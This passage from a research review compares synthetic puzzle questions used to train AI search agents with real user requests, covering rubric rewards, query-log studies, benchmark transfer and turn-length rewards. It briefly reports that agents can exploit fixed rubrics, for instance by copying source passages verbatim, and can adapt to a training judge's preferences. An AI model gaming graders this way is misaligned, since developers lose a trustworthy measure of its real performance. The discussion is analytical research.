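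Yamada and colleagues suggest that clicks are a noisy signal and note that only some of their questions had them. A click shows that a result looked promising, but the page may still have been wrong or useless. The agent also searched only slightly more than before, averaging 1.2 searches per question, up from 1.03. The experiment shows that a thousand largely real queries are enough to change how an agent writes, but it provides much less evidence that the agent became better at research.

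Logs record what people typed, which may be a poor guide to what they needed. Researchy Questions also leaves out simple factual queries by design, so it isn't a representative sample of the log it came from.

### DR Tulu and rubrics that change

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, used real requests on a larger scale to train an agent that writes long answers with citations. About 5,000 of its reinforcement learning questions came from users of Search Arena, a site where people put questions to two search-equipped models and vote for the better answer, and OpenScholar, a system that answers questions about scientific papers. Another 4,000 came from an earlier research dataset that already had rubrics, so a little over half of the total were logged requests.

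These requests are also a selected sample. People visit Search Arena to compare models, and may ask things there that they wouldn't otherwise need to know. The questions varied widely in quality, so Shao and colleagues had a model rate them from 1 to 5 and filtered them by rating. The supervised fine-tuning stage also included short-answer questions from HotpotQA and several synthetic sets.

Real questions don't come with rubrics, so a model has to write them. Each criterion has a weight, and a judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how well the answer meets it. The score is

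S = (sum of weight × judgment) / (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria for bad behavior have negative weights. Suppose three useful points have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and an answer gets 1, 0.5 and 0 for them. If it also fully displays a fault with a weight of −1, its overall score is (3 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 6, or 0.5.

An agent can learn to exploit a fixed rubric, for example by copying passages word for word from its sources so that every citation matches. Shao and colleagues therefore change the rubric during training. A model first runs a search on the question and writes criteria based on the results. These criteria stay in use throughout training. At each step, the model compares the agent's latest attempts and adds criteria that reward useful information the old ones missed or penalize tricks such as copying. The software removes added criteria on which all the attempts score the same,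 and keeps those with the widest spread of scores.

This partly answers the objection to *Sage-A1.5*'s method, because a later attempt can add evidence that the first search missed. It also keeps the rubric focused on differences the agent can learn from. But attempts can differ widely on something the user wouldn't care about, and the spread of scores doesn't show this.

In an experiment without the changing criteria, the researchers used only the science questions and compared three kinds of fixed rubric. Before this training, the model averaged 54.7 across four benchmarks. Rubrics written after a search raised the average to 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics written from the model's memory and 54.8 for one general rubric. Nearly all the gain from search-based rubrics came from the benchmark on scientific literature, while scores on two of the other three fell slightly. Searching seems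 to help a model write better criteria, but in this test the benefit was mostly limited to the subject of the training questions.

Adding the changing criteria added up to two more points. Across training runs, however, the agent with the highest training reward did not always do best on outside benchmarks. The researchers suspect that agents partly adapt to the preferences of the judge used in training, and that outside benchmarks sometimes give credit for things the training rubrics don't cover. Within a single run, a higher reward usually meant better results, so the rubrics are still useful.

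### Skills that natural trajectories rarely show

Even a perfect sample of requests might not teach an agent everything it needs, according to *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, an October 2026 paper by researchers from Peking University, Tencent and Renmin University. The paper focuses on how agents use evidence when sources copy or contradict one another.

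The 256 audited trajectories came from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao. In 85 of them, the agent cited several pages as separate support although they weren't independent, as when three websites repeat one press release. In another 32, the agent found conflicting evidence and didn't mention it.

The researchers wanted to train a small model to grade this behavior. Their grader applies a series of checks and stops at the first failure:

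1. Does the answer cite a relevant page for its main claim?
2. Does it cite more than one?
3. Are the sources independent?
4. If the sources disagree, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer attribute each side of a disagreement to the right sources or, if they agree, avoid overstating or understating their agreement?
6. If they disagree, does it weigh them sensibly by authority, date and consistency?

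Ordinary answers often fail early, so they provide few examples of the later checks. When the researchers generated answers with an eight-billion-parameter model, they got 2,636 examples for the first check but only 72 for attributing a disagreement. More answers from the same model would mostly add examples of early failures.

They therefore constructed the missing cases from real users' questions and the pages retrieved for them, adding documents only where a case needed a conflict or independent support. They then rewrote the answers so that each would pass or fail a chosen check, producing about 976 examples per check. With the same questions, number of examples and training method, training on the constructed cases instead of ordinary answers made a four-billion-parameter grader 12.6 percentage points more accurate and an eight-billion-parameter grader 20.2 points more accurate.

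The comparison favors the constructed data because the researchers built the test cases by the same procedure. The shortage also depends on which model writes the ordinary answers. A third of the Yuanbao trajectories passed every check that applied to them, so a stronger model should provide more examples of the later checks. Still, real conflicts between sources will be uncommon in any sample of everyday questions, so an agent trained on one will get little practice in handling them.

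The researchers also used their best small grader to train an agent. An independent judge's average rating of the agent's answers to 512 questions rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 7. The search results were fixed in advance, so the agent learned to make better use of the pages it was given but could not learn to search for better ones.

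## How synthetic questions differ from real requests

Puzzle writers and their critics agree that people rarely ask puzzle questions, but few have measured how far these questions differ from real requests. Filters cause part of the difference by discarding questions with changing or subjective answers, and the way models write questions causes more of it.

Synthetic questions can differ from real requests in topic, intent, length, ambiguity, time-sensitivity, answer form and difficulty. The table compares ORBIT's puzzle about the running time of *The Emoji Movie* with the SearchArt user's request about replacing two monitors with one.

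| Dimension | Film puzzle | Monitor request |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Cinema | Computer hardware |
| Intent | Find a fact | Decide what to buy |
| Length | Long, because of the clues | Long, because of the personal details |
| Ambiguity | Vague clues that should fit one answer | Depends on preferences the person may not have stated |
| Time-sensitivity | The running time won't change | Prices and models change often |
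| Answer form | "86 minutes" | A recommendation with reasons |
| Difficulty | Identifying the film | Weighing the evidence |

Obfuscating a synthetic question makes it vague but not necessarily ambiguous. People are vague because they forget to mention something, think it's obvious or haven't yet decided what they want. An agent can resolve an obfuscated question by searching more, but it may have to ask a person what they meant by a vague request.

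### Total variation distance

Once researchers have sorted two sets of questions into the same categories, they can express the gap between them as a single number. If pᵢ is the share of category i in one set and qᵢ is its share in the other, the total variation distance is

TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It is 0 when all the shares match and 1 when the sets have no category in common. The formula halves the sum because an excess in one category is balanced by an equal shortfall across the others, so the sum counts each difference twice.

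If 90% of training questions asked for a fact and 10% asked for advice, while 40% of users wanted a fact and 60% wanted advice, the distance between the two distributions would be ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. The developers would have to replace half of their training questions to match what users ask.

How much this matters depends on the agent. If an agent gets 80% of fact questions right and gives good advice 40% of the time, it will score 76% on the training mix and 56% on the users' mix. The 20-point drop is the distance (0.5) times the difference between the agent's two success rates (40 points). An agent that did equally well on both kinds of question would score the same on both mixes.

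The distance also depends on how broad the categories are. If all the advice questions in the training set are about shopping and all the users' are about health, splitting advice into those two topics gives three categories instead of two and raises the distance to ½ × (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.6), or 0.6. Splitting a category never reduces the distance, so a low figure may just mean that the categories were too broad.

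A study that publishes only some of its categories can still give a minimum for the distance, because the distance is at least as large as the difference in the share of any one category or group of categories.

### Generated and real queries in document search

At least three studies have compared generated queries directly with real ones. All three used the generated queries to test document search systems, and none examined questions for training search agents.

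*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) studied a chatbot for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) used search logs from the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) used queries from a 2023 contest for search systems.

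| Study | Real queries | Generated queries | Average words, real | Average words, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kucia and Gawlik | 322 | 1,851 | 6.8 | 15.7 |
| Hussain and Nielbo | 1,000 | 3,000, in three styles | 7 | 10 to 20 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | 51 | 31 | about 5.8 | about 8.6 |

(The averages in the last row follow from the word counts that Rahmani and colleagues publish.)

In all three, people's queries were shorter than the models'. One Warsaw student wrote just "Timetable?", while a typical generated question was about the administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester. A common query in the Danish logs is a bare topic such as "human anatomy".

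In the Warsaw study, students' questions were also concentrated on fewer sources than synthetic ones. Kucia and Gawlik asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies, and 89 replied. Google's Gemini Notebook, on its default settings, generated the synthetic questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. The students' questions drew on 53 sources, and the three most common accounted for 44.4% of the questions, compared with 165 sources and 15.1% for the synthetic set. The academic calendar alone answered a quarter of the student questions that had a usable source.

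Because of this concentration, a program could do fairly well on the students' questions without reading them. Always returning the five most requested pages would score 0.545, meaning that the right page would be among the five for 54.5% of the questions, compared with 0.233 on the generated questions. The best of the three search systems tested also scored 0.545 on the students' questions, the same as the list of popular pages. On the generated questions, the three systems scored between 0.820 and 0.896. The systems had no information about which pages students ask for most, although a chatbot could learn this after a few weeks of use.

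The topics also differed substantially. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the generated ones. Another 7.5% of the students' questions were about the academic calendar, and the model wrote none on that topic. These two categories alone put the total variation distance between the sets at 0.26 or more. Kucia and Gawlik report a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, of 0.203 bits, which implies that the distance is at most about 0.52. The small number of student questions doesn't explain the gap, because random samples of 165 generated questions typically differed from the full generated set by only 0.016 bits.

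The guaranteed answer behind each generated question may be a larger problem than any difference in topics. Of the students' questions, 49% had no single page that answered them, because they needed live data or personal details or were too ambiguous. The model wrote every generated question from a source that answered it. Pipelines that start from a web page or a graph of facts guarantee an answer in the same way.

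However, the students were filling in a survey, so they may have written differently than they would to a chatbot. Also, no one asked Gemini Notebook to imitate the students, and a prompt with examples of their questions might have narrowed the gap.

### Harder for one system, easier for another

Longer and more detailed questions are not always harder. In the Danish study, GPT-5.2 wrote queries from encyclopedia articles, and an older model rewrote them as keywords and as conversational questions. Hussain and Nielbo then tested whether the search system needed a language model's help, such as drafting a hypothetical answer and searching for articles that resemble it. They report that such help seemed necessary for over 90% of the generated queries. Only 27.8% of real queries needed it, because plain search already found something for the rest.

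Those percentages don't seem to measure the same thing. A real query counted as needing help if plain search returned no documents. For the generated keyword queries, help raised the share with at least one document by 32.9 points, to roughly 94%. Plain search must therefore have found something for about 60% of them, and by the rule for real queries only about 40% needed help. That is still more than 27.8%, but a much smaller gap than the headline suggests. (Returning a document doesn't mean returning a useful one, either.)

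With help, the system found documents for 86.4% of real queries, a smaller share than for the generated ones. So the real queries were easier for plain search but harder for the best method. Short queries often name an article, which helps a system that matches words, but they give little information to a system that matches meaning.

Rahmani and colleagues found that search systems generally scored higher on generated queries than on real ones. Systems built on GPT models did especially well on queries written by GPT-4. The systems ranked in a broadly similar order on both kinds of query, which suggests that generated queries can help developers choose between systems even if the scores are too high. The evidence is limited, though, because the study used only 18 queries from GPT-4 and 13 from T5, an older model.

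In the Warsaw study, a hybrid system, which matches both words and meaning, did best on the generated questions. On the students' questions it scored 0.527, slightly below the best system, and it took eight times as long as the fastest. A developer who had only the generated questions would have chosen a slower chatbot that was no better for students.

### What agents' search logs record

Logs from search agents are one possible source of real requests. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14.44 million search requests to DeepResearchGym, an open search service that other people's agents can call. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions of related searches, then used a language model to label a large sample of the sessions with two to ten searches.

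| Type of session | Share |
|---|---|
| Fact-seeking | 88.64% |
| Reasoning (comparison, analysis or multi-hop questions) | 7.41% |
| How-to | 3.96% |

This appears to support the puzzle writers, because a training set made up entirely of fact questions has a total variation distance of only 0.11 from this mix.

But a multi-hop question requires several linked facts, and most puzzles are multi-hop by design. Under these definitions, those puzzles arguably belong with the 7.41%. If every puzzle in the training set counts as reasoning, the distance rises to 0.93.

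The requests are also searches written by agents, and the logs don't include what people asked the agents. Someone might ask an agent whether to replace two monitors with one, and the agent might search for the width of a 32-inch screen and a particular model's price and refresh rate. The session would look like fact-seeking, although the person wanted advice.

The number of people behind the searches is unclear. The requests came from 558 client addresses, which sent an average of nearly 26,000 each, and 17% of all requests arrived in a single week. An address could equally belong to a product with thousands of users or to a laboratory running experiments.

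Ning and colleagues looked for signs of benchmark testing by comparing a million of the searches with questions from GAIA, FRAMES, Humanity's Last Exam and WebWalkerQA. Fewer than 0.4% were similar. This check doesn't cover BrowseComp, HotpotQA, Natural Questions or any of the synthetic training sets. It could also miss runs on the four benchmarks it does cover, because an agent's later searches may look little like the original question.

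Only 38% of the distinct searches occurred once, and 46% occurred at least four times. This gives some reason to suspect that the logs include reinforcement learning runs, in which agents attempt the same question repeatedly. Agents that get stuck would also repeat searches, and Ning and colleagues found that nearly a third of the steps within sessions were near-copies of the search before. The logs are weak evidence of what people want to know, though they are good evidence of how agents search.

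Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) ran three small open agents themselves for *A Picture of Agentic Search*, so they know where each search came from. Their dataset, ASQ, contains about 960,000 searches. The starting questions came from HotpotQA and from two collections of search-engine queries, MS MARCO and Researchy Questions.

About 16% of the starting questions contained spelling mistakes, compared with 5% of the agents' searches. Words such as "what" and "how" were 25% to 50% less common in the searches than in the questions. The agents evidently tidy up what people write, so someone reading only the search logs would think people write more carefully than they do.

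Pezzuti and colleagues also found that the searches had a less varied vocabulary than the starting questions. Between 62% and 78% of the words in the questions occurred only once, compared with 21% to 43% in the searches. Some of that difference is probably unavoidable, because an agent that searches four times about one question will use the same names each time.

ASQ offers a small comparison between a common source of training questions and queries that people typed. Its HotpotQA questions averaged 15.7 words, while those from MS MARCO averaged 6.4 and those from Researchy Questions 7.8. People wrote the HotpotQA questions too, but for a dataset. ASQ can't show what people ask search agents, because researchers chose the starting questions. About four fifths of its searches also came from one seven-billion-parameter model.

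### What people ask AI products

Studies of AI products record people's own requests, though most of these products do much more than search. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of them, and more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. A United Nations University summary of the study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, puts practical guidance at about 29% and seeking information at 24%, up from 14%.

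Information seeking is the closest of these categories to ordinary web search. But guidance often requires search too, such as when someone wants an exercise plan that suits an injury. A developer who trained an agent only on information seeking would leave out many requests that depend on facts from the web.

Another paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Information seeking declined only modestly over three years. Conversations in which people made a concrete request and also disclosed something personal grew to a fifth or more of use. The researchers derived topics from the conversations and found local needs, such as religion, health and earning money online, that a fixed list of categories had hidden. A comparison based on such a list would therefore understate the gap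 between training questions and real requests.

Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, is closer to a search agent than ChatGPT is. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examines how people use it. Productivity and workflow accounted for 36% of use and learning and research for 21%, according to TechDefused's *AI agents are becoming thinking partners at work*. eMarketer reports 16% for media and entertainment and 10% for shopping. Any of these categories could include requests for a single fact, so the shares can't be used to estimate how many requests have short answers.

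*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) collected 96,147 queries from users of a chatbot with web search, and used a model to pick out those that called for several rounds of searching, some analysis and a report. The model picked 44,019, or 46%. This share is surprisingly high, and it depends on the model's judgment of what a query called for. A person who types a few words about a company might be happy with two sentences, even if an agent could write ten pages.

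### Researchers' requests in detail

The most detailed breakdown of intent comes from Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, which has one tool that writes reports with citations and another that finds papers. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) released 258,935 queries from people who had agreed to share them, and used a model to label 30,000 of the queries. A query could have more than one label. The table gives the main intents.

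| Intent | Report tool | Paper finder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a broad topic | 51.6% | 65.0% | "GLP-1 and diabetes" |
| Explain a concept | 28.2% | 23.5% | "iot framework" |
| Understand a cause or relationship | 19.1% | 12.0% | How nighttime use of devices relates to sleep |
| Find a specific fact | 12.6% | 2.8% | The four core concepts of a psychological theory |
| Get advice on methods | 9.1% | 8.9% | How often to collect mosquitoes for dengue surveillance |
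| Compare alternatives | 7.3% | 3.8% | The trade-offs between two gases for etching silicon |

Suppose a training set contained only the single-answer questions that *QUEST* criticizes, and all of them counted as requests for a specific fact. Its total variation distance would be at least 0.87 from the report tool's queries, but could be as little as 0.11 from the DeepResearchGym sessions. Most of that difference probably arises because the report tool's queries are people's requests, while the DeepResearchGym sessions are agents' searches.

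Even so, 0.87 is probably too high for search agents in general. Asta's users are mostly doing research, and they chose a tool that writes literature summaries. The labels also describe queries, which don't always show what the user wants. Someone who types "piracetam efficacy" may want a survey of the evidence or just a yes or no.

Requests to Asta averaged 37 words in the report tool and 17 in the paper finder, compared with about 5 for searches on Semantic Scholar, the institute's conventional search site. This is closer to the length of puzzle questions, which average about 64 tokens in ORBIT. But people lengthen a request by pasting in a paragraph from a draft or specifying a citation style, while puzzle writers add clues. A few very long requests also raise the average, and short strings of keywords were still the most common style. Training questions could therefore match real requests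 in average length but differ in almost every other way.

People also change their requests after seeing an answer. Among users of the report tool, 18.8% submitted a near-duplicate of an earlier query, typically within 16 minutes. Most of the new queries made a small change, such as specifying a format or language. A training question has a fixed answer or marking scheme from the start, so an agent gets no practice with requirements that appear later. Haddad and colleagues suggest that such tools should clarify what the user wants before starting a long search.

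### Are real deep research requests harder?

*MiroEval* (2026) is one of the few papers to compare real and generated requests for long reports. The developers of the MiroThinker research agents built its benchmark of 100 tasks. They based 65 on requests made during internal testing, and 30 of those involve attachments such as images, PDFs or spreadsheets. A model wrote the other 35 from current web trends, using anonymized user requests as examples.

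Of the 100 tasks, 17 require a decision or recommendation, 16 require a comparison, and 15 require listing or verifying facts. The developers adjusted the mix to cover different skills, so these figures indicate the variety of tasks but not how often people make each kind of request.

Thirteen research systems attempted the 70 tasks without attachments, of which half were based on users' requests and half were generated. Twelve systems scored higher on the generated tasks, by 0.6 to 6.7 points out of 100, while Grok scored 5.2 points lower. On average, scores were about 2.8 points higher on the generated tasks. The same three systems scored highest on both kinds of task.

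*MiroEval* attributes the gap to the unclear goals, specialist jargon and multiple parts common in real requests. That is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't include users' original words. A model rewrote each request at one of three levels of difficulty, and the hardest level requires an agent to spot a contradiction or a false premise, so some of the extra difficulty may come from the rewriting. The generated tasks were also about recent, well-covered events, which makes claims easier to check. With 35 tasks of each kind, a difference of 2.8 points is modest evidence that real requests are harder.

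### The missing comparison

A brief search of the literature found no study that compares a published training set for search agents with requests to a deployed agent. Developers more often compare their questions with other synthetic sets or with benchmarks. For example, *OffSeeker* (2026) reports that an agent needed an average of 11.2 tool calls per question on 5,000 generated questions, far more than on questions from sets such as ASearcher. The paper concludes that its tasks better capture the uncertainty and long reasoning of real research problems. But real requests can take a lot of work for quite different reasons.

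Published topic shares are a first step in comparing synthetic questions with real requests. In *SearchArt*, health and biomedical science make up 9% of the research questions, fundamental research 11%, and energy and sustainability 6%. *DeepResearch Bench* sorts users' queries into a different list of 22 topics. To calculate a meaningful distance between the two sets, the same labeler would have to apply the same categories to both.

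Most of what such a study would need is already public. Researchers could mix Asta's queries with questions from ORBIT or another open training set, then have people or a model label them without knowing which set each came from. The labels would have to cover topic, the form of answer wanted, and time-sensitivity. The result would apply only to scientific research, because that is what people use Asta for.

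## Whether training on puzzles carries over to other requests

The gap between puzzles and real requests matters only if skill learned on puzzles fails to carry over to real requests. Researchers usually check this by running a puzzle-trained agent on other benchmarks. Most of these also require one short answer, so they are a better test of transfer to new subjects and easier questions than to new kinds of request.

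### Easier questions and unfamiliar subjects

Li and colleagues fine-tuned WebSailor only on trajectories with more than five tool calls, which might have made it worse at simple questions. But it scored higher than every other agent and model they tested on 200 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short factual questions. However, SimpleQA questions are much like puzzles without the obfuscation, and the test measured only accuracy, not how much searching each answer took.

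WebSailor's lead over WebDancer was smaller on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, than on BrowseComp. On GAIA, the 32B version of WebSailor scored 53.2% and the strongest version of WebDancer scored 51.5%, a difference of about two questions out of 103. On BrowseComp, the same two agents scored 10.5% and 3.8%. Li and colleagues found that many GAIA tasks need mathematics and computation, which WebSailor's training didn't emphasize.

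WebExplorer provides a cleaner comparison because Liu and colleagues tested the same agent before and after reinforcement learning on its puzzles, although the agent had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on them. The last column below divides each gain by the share of questions the agent got wrong before reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
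|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 7.9% | 15.7% | 7.8 | 8% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (in Chinese) | 21.3% | 32.0% | 10.7 | 14% |
| GAIA | 43.7% | 50.0% | 6.3 | 11% |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 47.5% | 53.7% | 6.2 | 12% |
| FRAMES | 72.6% | 75.7% | 3.1 | 11% |
| WebWalkerQA | 59.8% | 62.7% | 2.9 | 7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 16.0% | 17.3% | 1.3 | 2% |

Measured by errors removed, the agent improved about as much on the other search benchmarks as on BrowseComp, although only its BrowseComp score nearly doubled. This is good evidence that skill learned on puzzles carries over to other searches for a definite answer.

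Humanity's Last Exam is the exception. It consists of very hard academic questions, many of them in science and mathematics, while WebExplorer's training questions were about the sort of thing found in Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues cite the score of 17.3% as evidence of strong generalization and say that it beats earlier 32B models by nearly five points, but that margin is only over ASearcher. WebThinker-32B scored 15.8%, and AFM-32B scored higher than WebExplorer, at 18.0%. Liu and colleagues also give no score for the model before training, so most of the 17.3% may not be a result of the training. Exam questions too hard for most specialists are also no closer to everyday requests than BrowseComp puzzles are.

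### From short answers to long ones

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *SearchSwarm* whether an agent trained on short answers can write long ones. They fine-tuned Tongyi DeepResearch, an existing search agent, on trajectories for questions from two puzzle sets, REDSearcher and OpenSeeker. None of the questions was open-ended.

Training on the trajectories taught the agent to delegate. A main agent splits up the problem and writes a brief for each part, explaining why that part matters and what is already known. A helper, which is the same model with an empty context, searches and returns a short report with citations. The main agent then decides which findings to accept and where to look next.

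The team tested the result on four benchmarks that require long answers. ScholarQA-v2 and ResearchQA cover research questions, HealthBench covers health, and DeepResearch Bench requires reports.

| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch (starting point) | SearchSwarm | DR Tulu | OpenAI Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-v2 | 46.5 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 79.6 |
| HealthBench | 46.2 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
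| ResearchQA | 66.7 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 79.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 40.6 | 44.4 | 45.4 | 46.9 |
| Average | 50.0 | 64.2 | 65.6 | 64.9 |

SearchSwarm came within 1.4 points of DR Tulu, which was trained with reinforcement learning on requests for long answers. This is the best evidence that puzzle training carries over to a different kind of task. However, the comparison favors SearchSwarm, which has thirty billion parameters to DR Tulu's eight billion. DR Tulu started from Qwen3-8B, which averaged only 36.6.

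More than half of SearchSwarm's total gain came from ScholarQA-v2. The average gain on the other three benchmarks was 8.0 points. The training may have helped with ScholarQA-v2's questions about scientific papers by teaching the agent to cite sources. The main agent had to explain each puzzle answer fully and cite its evidence, even when the answer was a single name.

Delegation is another possible cause. Tongyi DeepResearch never called a helper when Lan and colleagues gave it the option, so it had to fit all its reading into one context, while SearchSwarm could spread the reading over several. Even without training, the instructions for delegating raised the score of another model, DeepSeek V3.2, from 47.7% to 57.7% on 200 BrowseComp questions.

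Lan and colleagues attribute the carryover to practice in delegating and in writing cited explanations. If they are right, the form of the question matters less than what the agent has to do to answer it. A developer could then keep short, checkable answers for filtering and teach the agent to write at length by requiring an explanation in every trajectory.

### Training on a wider range of tasks

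*QUEST* argues that training on questions with single answers doesn't generalize to the range of tasks people give research agents. Its main evidence is a comparison between Tongyi DeepResearch, trained on such questions, and QUEST-30B, trained on rubric-based tasks. Both started from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Tongyi DeepResearch | QUEST-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | One hidden fact | 43.4 | 37.0 |
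| Humanity's Last Exam | An answer to an academic question | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GAIA | An answer to an assistant's task | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | One hidden fact, from a fixed set of documents | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| WideSearch | Many facts of the same kind | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| Mind2Web 2 | A cited answer that meets many conditions | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench | A report | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| LiveResearchBench | A report | 56.3 | 74.1 |

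Each agent generally did better on tasks like the ones it trained on, but the training questions were far from the only difference between the agents. QUEST-30B also trained on about 1.4 million examples of summarizing its progress and extracting information from pages, and it used software that condenses its context when it gets too long. The team didn't train a version that differed only in its questions.

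Some of the benchmarks also share a format with QUEST's training tasks, which use rubric trees from Mind2Web 2 and the four criteria for reports from DeepResearch Bench. Training therefore prepared QUEST-30B for the marking schemes as well as the tasks, just as training on puzzles prepares agents for BrowseComp.

SearchSwarm's results weaken the case further. The model is the same size as QUEST-30B and had no reports in its fine-tuning data, but it scored 44.4 on DeepResearch Bench, less than a point below QUEST-30B. That difference is too small to mean much, because the benchmark has only 100 tasks and the two teams ran their tests separately.

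Training on long answers can also fail to carry over. *QUEST* reports that DR Tulu succeeded on only 1.6% of the tasks in Mind2Web 2, although it had scored 45.5 on DeepResearch Bench. DR Tulu's small size may partly explain the low score, and a rival team ran the test. Still, the result suggests that an agent can learn to write a good report without learning to satisfy a long list of exact conditions.

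The QUEST team used Tongyi DeepResearch as the teacher for its training trajectories. The agent had five attempts at each task, then more attempts at failed ones with hints about what had gone wrong. It met every requirement at least once on 5,070 of the 5,934 tasks with checkable answers (85%), so an agent trained on puzzles could often do the searching for much more varied tasks. For the open-ended tasks, however, the team had GPT-5.2 polish the final reports, which suggests that Tongyi DeepResearch lacked skill in writing them.

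Human readers also found Tongyi DeepResearch's reports weak. Four annotators ranked reports by four systems on the 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks without knowing which system had written which. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.83 for OpenAI's system, 2.09 for Google's, 2.29 for QUEST and 3.79 for Tongyi DeepResearch. If there were no ties, Tongyi DeepResearch came last at least 79% of the time. The other systems may have had newer underlying models, so training questions may not account for the whole difference.

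Adding open-ended tasks isn't enough by itself, either, because their effect can depend on how the agent learns from them. The larger QUEST agent's supervised fine-tuning included 1,958 such tasks, but its scores on the report benchmarks fell below those of the untrained model. Those scores rose substantially only with reinforcement learning, which slightly lowered the agent's scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam.

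### A mixture that includes users' questions

*SearchArt* trained an agent on a mix of puzzles, research questions inferred from published surveys, and questions modeled on those of real users. The agent's scores rose on all five benchmarks after training, but the paper did not settle whether more realistic questions help.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
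| BrowseComp | 61.0 | 70.06 | 9.06 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 62.1 | 74.39 | 12.29 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 58.43 | 63.49 | 5.06 |
| WideSearch | 61.1 | 64.0 | 2.9 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 44.7 | 52.55 | 7.85 |

The team ran both models itself only on BrowseComp-Plus and DeepResearch Bench. For the other three benchmarks, the original model's score comes from its developer, whose setup may have been different.

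The improvement on reports is large, but it could have come from any part of the mixture, because the team didn't train a version without the user-style questions or one with only the puzzles. For DeepResearch Bench, the team also used software that builds an outline, has the agent write each chapter separately, and then combines the chapters, so the score reflects that software as well as the agent's training.

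The team didn't test the agent on users' requests, although it had collected people's questions and ratings. It could have set aside some of those questions, had both versions of the agent answer them, and asked people which answers they preferred. That would have tested much more directly whether the user-style questions served their purpose.

### Human-written tasks can be narrow too

Tasks written by people don't necessarily prepare an agent for the variety of the web. Mind2Web and WebLINX, two human-made collections of tasks and demonstrations, cover only a limited set of popular sites. *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*, by Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, studies agents that click and type on websites. The researchers had a language model write a task for each of 150,000 sites, such as comparing the prices of two Nikon cameras. An agent attempted the tasks, and a judge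 model picked out the successful attempts.

They then trained some agents on all the human demonstrations from one collection, either WebLINX or Mind2Web, and others on a mixture of 80% human and 20% synthetic demonstrations. The two kinds of agent did about equally well on the collections' own tests. On 500 held-out tasks from more varied sites, the agents trained only on human demonstrations did poorly. Adding synthetic data raised accuracy by 149.0% for WebLINX and 156.3% for Mind2Web, to about two and a half times the original level. Accuracy is the share of steps at which an agent chose both the right page element and the right action.

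The test favored the synthetic data because its 500 tasks came from the same process. An action counted as right if it matched what the original agent had done in an attempt that the judge accepted. An agent trained on that agent's other attempts would have learned its habits, which may explain some of the improvement. The tasks also involved finding things on a given site, not searching the web for an answer.

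Even so, a test on familiar sites would have missed the weakness. Trabucco and colleagues also found that people are poor at writing tasks for sites they don't know. On the least popular sites, only about 40% of human-written tasks were feasible, compared with more than 80% of those written by models. Models may therefore be the better choice when the training data covers too few sites, and people when it has too few tasks that reflect what users want.

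### Searching for too long

The persistence that a hard puzzle requires can waste time and money on a simple request. Li and colleagues acknowledge that WebSailor sometimes makes several tool calls for seemingly simple questions, but say that in many of these cases it is checking its first answer against other sources. Such checking is sensible for a question about a medicine, but less so for one about the length of a film.

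The *SearchArt* team found a clearer problem during reinforcement learning. Many attempts ran out of context because the agent kept making repetitive, unproductive searches, not because websites or tools had failed. The team added a penalty for redundant tool use. It also gave each attempt a reward based on its number of turns, as a share of the maximum allowed. If the maximum is 100, which was the limit on tool-call turns in training, the published formula gives these values:

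| Turns | Reward for length |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.96 |
| 5 | −0.75 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.5 |
| 20 to 70 | 1 |
| 75 | 0.5 |
| 90 | −0.25 |
| 100 | −1 |

The formula discourages quick answers almost as strongly as endless searching. A plain question about the running time of *The Emoji Movie* takes one search and one page visit to answer. An agent that stopped there would get close to the lowest possible reward for length, while one that kept searching until turn 20 and gave the same answer would get the highest.

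The effect on training depends on this reward's weight relative to the reward for a correct answer, which *SearchArt* doesn't give. The training method ignores any question that the agent gets right on every attempt, which excludes most questions as easy as this one. That limits the harm, but it also gives the agent little practice in recognizing when it has found enough.

In the team's tests, most of the extra searching came in the longest attempts. On BrowseComp, the median stayed at 20 turns after training, while the average rose from 34.1 to 37.6 and the cutoff for the longest tenth of attempts rose from 81 to nearly 99. The team considers this a strength, because the agent spends more effort on difficult questions. But even a typical BrowseComp question is hard, and neither *SearchArt* nor Li and colleagues report how many searches their agents make on easy questions.

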